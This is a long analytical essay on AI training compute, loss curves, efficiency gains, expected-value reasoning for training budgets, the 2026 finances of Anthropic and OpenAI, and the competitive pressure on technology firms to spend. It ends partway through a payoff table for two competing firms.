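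Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. Fable 5.2, the best released model, is 0.013 below Mythos Preview, about half the unreleased model's drop of 0.025. The evidence for a faster fall therefore depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Counting them may also exaggerate the change, because released models existed for some time before their release dates. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no comparable flat stretch beforehand.

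Kaplan's main evidence is a set of models whose loss barely differs although their abilities do. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
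| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, because OpenAI added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The same table shows that pretraining still helped: GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Pachocki does not dispute that later training also improves a model, and his essay lists the omission of chain-of-thought reasoning among the weaknesses of loss as a measure. The two scientists differ over how much weight to put on loss.

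The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching break. In a note of December 5, METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so a company that improves this second skill can raise its scores without lowering its loss. On this account, OpenAI's scores rose through better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 better pretraining produced part of the rise instead. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

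### How much compute the largest runs use

The loss curves are compatible with two possible meanings of "ever larger training runs": that a single run uses more compute than the last one, or that a company uses more compute for research overall, including experiments and models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in a single training run of a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of a run about 3.5-fold. A dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as many operations each year. After three years at these rates, a run uses 125 times the compute and costs 43 times as much. Cheaper computation accounts for only a small part of the growth in compute, and the rest comes from companies spending more.

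However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote on the day of Kaplan's article that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less.

For comparison, 10^26 FLOP is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. It would be enough to train a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. A series of runs that started with GPT-3 in 2020 and grew 5 times a year would have passed that level around the end of 2023, and by the middle of 2026 would have reached about 5 × 10^27, some 50 times McCandlish's figure. (GPT-3 was an exceptionally large run for its year, so a line drawn through typical large runs would be lower.)

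Epoch AI's trend and McCandlish's statement can both be true. The trend follows the largest runs at any company, and an average over six years can hide a recent slowdown. McCandlish described most of Anthropic's released models, so a few others, or unreleased ones, could have been larger. McCandlish also gave only an upper limit, so Anthropic's runs may well have grown while staying below it. But the disclosure does rule out the idea that every advance at the frontier needs a run of record size. It is also a reason to treat outside estimates with care, because companies seldom publish the numbers needed to correct them.

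Kaplan goes further and predicts that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single run above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has a policy interest in this prediction, because laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have safety duties, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. That is a reason to expect total research compute to grow even if single runs stop getting larger.

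### Doing more with the same compute

A run of fixed size can produce a better model each year because developers find more efficient methods. They choose better text, change the network's design, adjust the size of the update steps or reduce wasted chip time. Some of these changes reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, while others make the same operations finish sooner.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures both effects together. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speedup. The average improvement was only about 4%, but each one multiplied the effect of those before it.

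A small model tuned intensively for one target may not represent a commercial model, and some tricks stop working at larger sizes. Ho and colleagues nevertheless estimate a similar figure for real models, with the compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A developer can use the improvement to train the same model with less compute or to train a better model. If the developer trains a better model a year from now and also uses 5 times as much compute, the run is equivalent to one with about 30 times the compute at today's efficiency.

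More efficient methods are how Anthropic could advance without record training runs, but scale still helps. An efficient method usually improves large runs as well as small ones, so a competitor with the same methods and more chips would still expect a lower loss. Efficiency lowers the loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, and the scaling law describes how that loss changes as the developer adds more.

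### What sped up progress at Anthropic

METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that growth in compute does not explain the company's recent acceleration. According to thezvi's summary of the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's work on research probably accounts for most of the difference.

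Outsiders can't check much of this. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace.

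A rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread to which the blogger still adds. In this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024, which Epoch AI dates to around the arrival of reasoning models, was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, when its rate of progress also roughly doubled. Both companies have therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic's change may be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

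Reinforcement learning after pretraining does not lower the base model's loss, so if it explained all of the acceleration, the loss on Anthropic's curve should have kept falling at its old pace. The loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which suggests that better pretraining contributed too. The change is smaller among released models, however, so reinforcement learning could still account for much of the acceleration. More time would help settle this, since a late gain from reinforcement learning should level off into a steady rate of progress, whereas AI that improves AI research should keep raising that rate.

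METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun gives a little evidence of what AI could contribute earlier in the year. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 per run to speed up a version from March 2026, which volunteers had already optimized heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimates that people need 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1%, so the better result was worth less than $4,000 of human labor. Both models are older than those that Anthropic's researchers had by October, and most easy improvements had already been made. The experiment shows that automated research was only modestly useful at that stage, but it is weak evidence about the following months.

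### Where the rest of the research compute goes

People who worked on the speedrun told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. Large companies also use most of their computing power for work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that those runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, trial runs, generating training data and models that never became products.

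This figure supports the second meaning of "ever larger", total compute for research, and shows that this total can grow at a very different rate from the compute used in final runs. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute on final runs and 90 on everything else. If it increases only the 90 fivefold, its total becomes 4.6 times as large, although no released model took more compute than before. If it instead doubles the compute in its final runs, its total rises by only 10%.

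The estimate covers one company in one year, and 2024 may have been unusual. If OpenAI was struggling to scale up pretraining at the time, as gw argues, unsuccessful large runs would count as research and make the share of final runs look small. Still, the reasons to spend heavily on experiments apply to other companies and years. Developers need many small runs to fit a scaling law. They also need some fairly large experiments before they can rely on a result at large scale, because some methods that look best in short runs do worse in long ones, as Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

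### Why runs do not simply last longer

A developer can also make a single run larger by using the same chips for more months. Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months, because a run started later on better chips would outperform one that lasted longer than that.

Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date, and a run keeps the chips and methods it starts with. An earlier start gives more time but older equipment. If the effective computing power available to a new run grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on the chosen date achieves an amount of training proportional to

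L × e^(−g × L)

The slope of this expression is zero when L = 1/g, so that is the best length. A limit of nine months, or 0.75 years, corresponds to g = 1.33, which means that effective computing power grows about 3.8 times a year. At that rate, runs that finish on the same day compare as follows:

| Length of run | Effective training, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% |
| 6 months | 93% |
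| 9 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 96% |
| 18 months | 74% |
| 24 months | 50% |

The two-year run starts 15 months before the nine-month run but ends up with half as much training. Run lengths near the best one yield almost as much training, so a company gives up little by stopping at six months.

The nine-month limit depends on larger clusters and better methods as well as better chips. With better chips alone, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's trends in compute and cost, and the best length for a training run would be 2.8 years. The case for a nine-month limit is also weaker if a developer can move a run to new chips partway through or apply new methods to a half-trained model.

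The limit leaves little room to increase a single run's compute by training for longer. If the largest runs now last three to four months, extending them to nine would multiply their compute by about 2.6 on the same chips, which is less than one year's growth at Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year. A company could do this only once. After that, a developer who wants a larger run has to use more chips at once, or better ones.

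## 2018 to 2026: how expected value came to justify larger training budgets

A scaling law predicts only the loss, so to decide whether to fund a larger, more expensive training run, a developer must also estimate what the better model will earn. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI pointed out how fast training compute was growing. By 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. In 2026, company accounts began to show how these investments were performing.

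### From a trend in compute to a case for spending

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published the blog post "AI and Compute" in 2018. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes their main finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced only 12-fold growth. The remaining factor of about 25,000 had to come from other sources, most of which cost money, such as using many more chips at once.

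Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 11-fold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if it continued. Even if the price of computation halved every 18 months, the cost of the largest run would rise nearly sevenfold a year. If the largest run cost $10 million in 2018, its counterpart would cost about $3 billion in 2021 and $140 billion in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute and cost have both grown more slowly since then.

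Greg Brockman used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in many fields, might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data, which measure the compute developers used but not the results they got, could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the achievements of those years took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, progress should slow down once budgets stop growing.

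Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, made a more general argument for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, the same budget buys four times as much after three years, and a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that can't.

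Taken literally, this is advice about methods, and a researcher could follow it without spending more by waiting for prices to fall. It became an argument for larger budgets when combined with the scaling laws, which let developers estimate the loss they would reach if they bought the extra computation now.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He linked Sutton's argument to a preference, common among newcomers to AI, for massive computing power over specialized designs. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast methods have improved suggests that developers need both.

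Altman added the economic part in February 2025, in *Three Observations*:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of steady increases in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

The first observation means that each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement, so each improvement costs more than the last. The third is supposed to make up for this, because each improvement is also worth much more than the last. Altman illustrated this value by imagining a software agent that works like a fairly junior engineer, and then a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. The essay does not measure the value.

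### A run that will probably fail can still be worth funding

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. If it succeeds, it earns $10 billion after the cost of serving customers, and if it fails, it earns nothing. With a probability of success p,

expected profit = p × $10 billion − $1 billion

The expected profit is zero when p, the probability of success, is 10%. At 20% it is $1 billion, although the firm still has an 80% chance of losing its whole investment. An investor can therefore think a run will probably fail and still want to fund it.

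The expected-value calculation depends on the size of the payoff, which nobody can measure in advance. If success would earn $5 billion, a $1 billion run needs a 20% chance of success to break even. If success would earn $1 trillion, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Someone who believes that AGI would be worth trillions can therefore justify almost any budget.

### The best budget when returns diminish

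A real run does not simply succeed or fail. A little more compute makes the model a little better, so the developer has to choose a size. Suppose that the value of a model to its developer grows with the logarithm of its training compute, C, and that each unit of compute costs c:

profit = a × ln(C) − c × C

Increasing a run's compute by 1% adds about 1% of *a* to its value, whatever the size of the run. If *a* is $10 billion, each extra 1% of compute is worth about $100 million.

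The profit is highest where its slope is zero:

a / C − c = 0, which gives c × C = a

The left side of the last equation is the total cost of the run, so the best budget is exactly a. With a at $10 billion:

| Budget | Cost of 1% more compute | Value of 1% more compute | Profit, compared with the best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $14.0 billion lower |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $1.9 billion lower |
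| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $3.1 billion lower |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $67.0 billion lower |

Diminishing returns limit the training budget, but the limit rises in proportion to a, so they are no reason to keep the budget small. If a firm gets ten times as many customers, and the same improvement therefore earns ten times as much, it should spend ten times as much on training. Cheaper chips don't change the best budget in this formula. If c halves, the firm spends the same amount and gets twice the compute.

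The table also shows that overspending by a given factor reduces profit more than underspending by the same factor. Even the best budget under the formula can lose money. If C₀ is the compute at which a model's value is zero, the value at compute C is a × ln(C / C₀), and the best run is profitable only if it uses more than about 2.7 times C₀.

Altman's third observation, that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, is a much stronger assumption. If intelligence is ln(C) and value grows only exponentially with it, value is proportional to e^(k × ln C), or C^k, for some constant k. There is still a best budget if k is below 1, but if k is above 1, each extra dollar eventually earns more than the one before, and no budget is too large. Faster-than-exponential growth eventually has the same effect, even if k starts below 1. So whether spending should level off or keep climbing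 depends mostly on how value grows with capability, which scaling laws don't measure.

Amodei, who by then headed Anthropic, gave an argument closer to the logarithmic formula in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training. Moving another $20 billion into training would make the training budget only 1.4 times as large. Amodei expects the money to do more good if the company spends it on serving customers or hiring engineers, because returns are logarithmic. Under the formula, if $50 billion is the best training budget, the extra $20 billion adds 50 × ln(1.4), or about $17 billion, in value, for a loss of $3 billion. Patel objected that even diminishing returns could be very high if the product is a genius.

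### Small runs first, large commitments later

Developers can improve the odds by buying information before they commit themselves. Take the $1 billion run with a 10% chance of earning $10 billion, which only just breaks even. The developer first spends $50 million on small runs. Suppose these look promising in 90% of the cases in which the full run would succeed, and in 20% of the cases in which it would fail:

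- The small runs look promising 27% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2).
- When they do, the full run has a one in three chance of success (0.09 / 0.27).
- If the developer goes ahead only in those cases, the expected profit is 0.09 × $10 billion − 0.27 × $1 billion − $0.05 billion, or $580 million.

The small runs have turned a break-even bet into one with a positive expected return, mainly by letting the developer avoid most of the failures. Scaling laws make these tests possible, as OpenAI showed when it forecast GPT-4's loss.

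Developers can also spend in stages from one model to the next. If runs cost $10 million, $100 million and then $1 billion, a developer who stops after a disappointing second model has lost $110 million. Developers also learn from each release what customers will pay, which they can't learn from a loss curve.

Data centers are harder to buy in stages. Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so it has to order capacity for the next model before it knows how the current one will sell. But about $214 billion of its commitments, roughly a quarter of the total, come with termination rights or conditions still to be met, such as a partner obtaining finance, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's share prospectus.

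### Falling prices and aging chips

A lower loss does not necessarily bring in more revenue, as the short commercial life of GPT-4.5 suggests, and even a successful model sells at its highest price only briefly. Suppose a model initially earns $4 billion a year, and the price of AI at its level falls tenfold every 12 months, as Altman says. If use stayed constant, the model would earn only $1.7 billion over its whole life (4 / ln 10). If use grew fivefold a year, it would earn $5.8 billion. The return on the training run therefore depends on how much use grows as prices fall.

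Demand at Anthropic has so far responded strongly to lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

Chips also lose value. Epoch AI's trends imply that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a firm could replace the computing power of a new $1 billion cluster for about $710 million after one year, $360 million after three and $190 million after five, so the owner has to earn back most of the cost early. A shortage like the one in 2026 can hold up the value of old chips for a while. That year, Anthropic had to pay significantly more for short-term capacity than under its long-term contracts. But an owner who counts on shortage prices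 will earn less than expected when supply catches up.

### A good bet can still bankrupt the firm

An expected value is an average over all outcomes, including those in which the firm goes bankrupt. Suppose a firm invests all its capital each year in a project that triples the money 80% of the time and loses everything otherwise. Its expected capital grows 2.4-fold a year, to about 80 times the starting amount after five years, but it has a 67% chance of going bankrupt by then. If it risks only half its capital each year, a good year doubles the capital and a bad year halves it, so a bad year never bankrupts the firm. Four good years and one bad one leave it with eight times its starting capital.

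Amodei illustrated this problem to Patel with Anthropic's own growth. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to build, Anthropic would have to order the compute for $1 trillion in revenue well in advance, perhaps committing to spend $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could prevent bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual compute bill.

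This holds even for someone confident about the technology, because a firm can be right about the technology and still fail if revenue arrives a year later than it expected. Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, but was much less sure how quickly customers would start to pay for it.

Patel asked why, on such a forecast, Anthropic did not buy far more. Amodei answered that the company was buying about as much as the biggest firms, enough to benefit if things went well but not enough for tenfold growth to continue. The industry as a whole was buying closer to the amount Patel had in mind. Amodei guessed that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion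 to $4.5 trillion a year.

Investors are not always as worried about a firm's bankruptcy as the firm is. Someone who owns shares in ten AI developers can absorb the failure of one or two, and may want all ten to take large risks. But diversification only protects against failures that happen independently. Most AI firms depend on the same customers adopting the same technology, so a delay in demand would hurt them all at once.

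### Why a profitable model can belong to a loss-making company

Amodei argues that the underlying business is sound. In another invented example, a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it reports a loss of $7 billion. As long as each training run costs ten times as much as the last, the company keeps losing money even though every model is profitable.

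When the growth in training costs slows down, profit depends mainly on how well the company predicted demand. Amodei's example of a company with $100 billion of compute assumes that each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in three dollars. Customers get what they ask for, and research gets the rest:

| Revenue from customers | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
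|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

A company that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates it makes a large profit but has little compute left to train its next model.

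Patel doubted that one can separate a model's accounts from its successor's, because without a next model, a developer would earn good margins for perhaps two months and then lose them to a better competitor. If so, the $10 billion is part of the cost of staying in business, and the profit on the old model is partly an illusion. Amodei replied that training runs cannot outgrow the economy forever, so their cost must eventually level off. Neither could say when, and if the cost levels off after revenue does, the profits will come too late.

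### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders can check some of this. These are the figures that Nolan takes from the prospectus:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
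| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge alone, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. (Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.)

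Amodei had told Patel that a company that underestimates demand should be very profitable and short of compute for research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at $68 billion a year, ahead of even the tenfold growth that he had not dared to plan for. The company was short of compute, as he had predicted, but it bought $5 billion of extra capacity on short-term contracts, and the high price pushed it into a loss, though not a ruinous one.

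Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. The commitments run as far as 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Nearly half of the spending falls before the end of 2030, including about $70 billion in the 12 months from October 2026.

The near-term spending looks manageable. 吕 puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To pay $70 billion and keep to that share, the company needs about $120 billion of revenue over the 12 months, which it would reach by growing 24% a quarter, half the latest rate. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), the share sale raised another $81 billion and, together with a private sale of $26 billion, left the company with about $230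 billion in cash.

The later years are harder to judge. The payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Keeping them at the same share of revenue would require sales of $200 billion a year, three times the current rate. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Yahoo Finance that Anthropic might return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses, according to Hindustan Times.

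### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had revenue of $13 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by $1 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew by $3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

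In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July has about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the later figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may only reflect a wider definition. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* sets out the rest of the forecast for 2026 to 2030:

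| | Total for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$856 billion |
| Other spending | −$262 billion |
| Shortfall | −$278 billion |

The shortfall is smaller than the $305 billion that OpenAI projected in May. But it is the difference between revenue and spending, which are both very large, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If revenue were 10% below the forecast and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow by 30%, to $362 billion. The forecast already depends on annual revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

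More recent figures are consistent with this. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to $105 billion. In July, OpenAI expected the $122 billion it had raised in March to run out by 2028, so the outcome depends on whether investors are willing to cover the shortfall for several years.

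### Who gains if the technology works

The optimistic case for investors rests on growth. Amodei told Patel that it was hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars a year before 2030, and the most recent accounts show that Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Investors were so keen to buy shares in Anthropic that about half of the institutions that asked for them received none.

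But high demand for the shares is weak evidence of future profit. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX suggests in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) that some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company, even if its long-term profits were uncertain. Others doubt that the industry's spending will pay off soon. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* also mentions the threat from cheaper open-source tools.

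AI could also be enormously valuable without repaying its investors. Suppose firms invest $100 billion in a technology worth $300 billion to its users, but competition keeps the price so low that the firms collect only $60 billion of that value. The users gain $240 billion, the firms lose $40 billion, and society as a whole is $200 billion better off. The firms would need to collect a third of the value to break even.

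Altman's essay makes a version of this point when it compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread through almost all of the economy while few people now think about transistor companies. Altman meant this as good news, and for users it is. But the essay's third observation is about social and economic value, and a firm that counts all of that value in its expected-value calculation will spend too much, because it will receive only part of it. Amodei made a similar point about medicine, that a cure for every disease would be worth a vast amount to patients but it is unclear how much of that value an AI company would receive.

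How much the firms keep depends on competition. Amodei expects three or four large developers, as in cloud computing, because entering the business costs so much. He thinks their models differ enough for each to charge more than it costs to serve customers. Patel pointed out that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI methods, which should make it hard for any developer to keep a lead.

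The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, likewise treats the two questions separately. AI could raise productivity in many sectors, but the Bank is uncertain how large the gains will be, when they will come and whether companies can turn them into revenue. For investments in AI to pay off, it said, businesses must adopt the technology widely and profitably, infrastructure plans must succeed, and finance must stay easy to get (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) has the full list).

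### When lenders carry the risk

When companies borrow to build data centers, disappointing returns can cause losses for lenders and possibly the lenders' other customers, as well as for the shareholders who chose to take the risk. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report the Bank's warning of November 26, 2026. The hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that pay for many AI data centers, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The AI sector was borrowing more than most governments do in a year. The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that trouble in one part of it was increasingly likely to spread.

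Anthropic's contracts show how such links arise. Lenders have little evidence of how a young company would get through a bad period. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom and Google have therefore agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data-center partner Fluidstack stops paying, since both profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips they supply. This makes the loans cheaper and lets Anthropic build more, but in a bad year for Anthropic, its suppliers would lose both a customer and the money they had guaranteed.

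Developers also depend on their suppliers' access to finance. According to Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips, and that if they lost it, capacity Anthropic had already contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A loss of confidence among lenders could therefore hold back a developer whose own sales were still growing.

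Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has pointed to a difference from the internet bubble of around 2000. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*, a Polish report from December 2025, quotes him as saying that today's large AI companies have positive cash flows and are not built on hope alone, though that doesn't mean they will all win. His description fits the established technology firms better than OpenAI, which expects to use up cash for years. In July 2026 the Bank still saw little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money.

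## 2019 to 2026: how competition between technology firms raises spending

A firm that weighs the cost of a training run against its likely revenue also has to guess what its rivals will do. If a competitor releases a better model first, customers may leave, and a budget that looked sensible may prove too small. Executives have given this reason for spending more, privately and in public.

### What executives wrote and said

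In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about the work of OpenAI and of Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. The email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust investigation of Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*).

Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, admitted to having been "highly dismissive" of these laboratories while they were competing to win games. That changed when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. Microsoft had tried to copy BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Although Microsoft had Google's design, training the model took about six months because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least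 six months when Microsoft began, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones.

The lead was already visible in those products. On one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of [machine learning] scale". Nadella replied the same day, copying the chief financial officer, that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and at least $10 billion more later, according to Confino.

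The email is good evidence of motive because Scott wrote it to colleagues and had no need to reassure shareholders. But much of it is redacted, so there may have been other reasons. Scott also wrote it before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. He was worried that Microsoft could not train large models quickly, and the visible text contains no forecast of what even larger models would achieve.

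Google had a capable language model, LaMDA, but had not released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later, and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's launch determined when Google acted, but it doesn't show how much Google would otherwise have spent.

By July 2024, investors were asking whether the industry was building too much. When an analyst raised this on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Google could use any surplus in its other businesses, and that the equipment would last a long time. The analyst also asked whether models would soon stop improving for lack of new data. Pichai replied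 that more efficient methods would keep improving them either way, so the scaling laws were not the only reason to invest.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar comparison in September 2025. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble and said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). But he saw a higher risk "on the other side", in building too slowly if superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people, turned out to be possible soon. Meta had committed at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, although that figure also covers other domestic operations and new staff, according to Fortune (2025).

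Both men were defending their own budgets, so they had reason to make the spending sound prudent. Pichai's point about surplus capacity is also stronger for buildings than for chips, which lose value quickly. Still, the comparison makes sense, because a firm that builds too slowly loses much more if its rivals are building quickly.

### Why each firm invests whatever the other does

Suppose two firms share a market that yields $100 billion in profit before the cost of training. Each can hold back or spend an extra $30 billion on a larger model. If both do the same, they split the market equally. If only one invests, its better model attracts customers and it takes $90 billion of the $100 billion. After the cost of training, the two firms are left with these profits:

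| | Firm B holds back | Firm B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A: $50 billion, B: $50 billion | A: $10 billion, B: $60 billion |
| **Firm A invests** | A: $60 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $20 billion, B: $20 billion |

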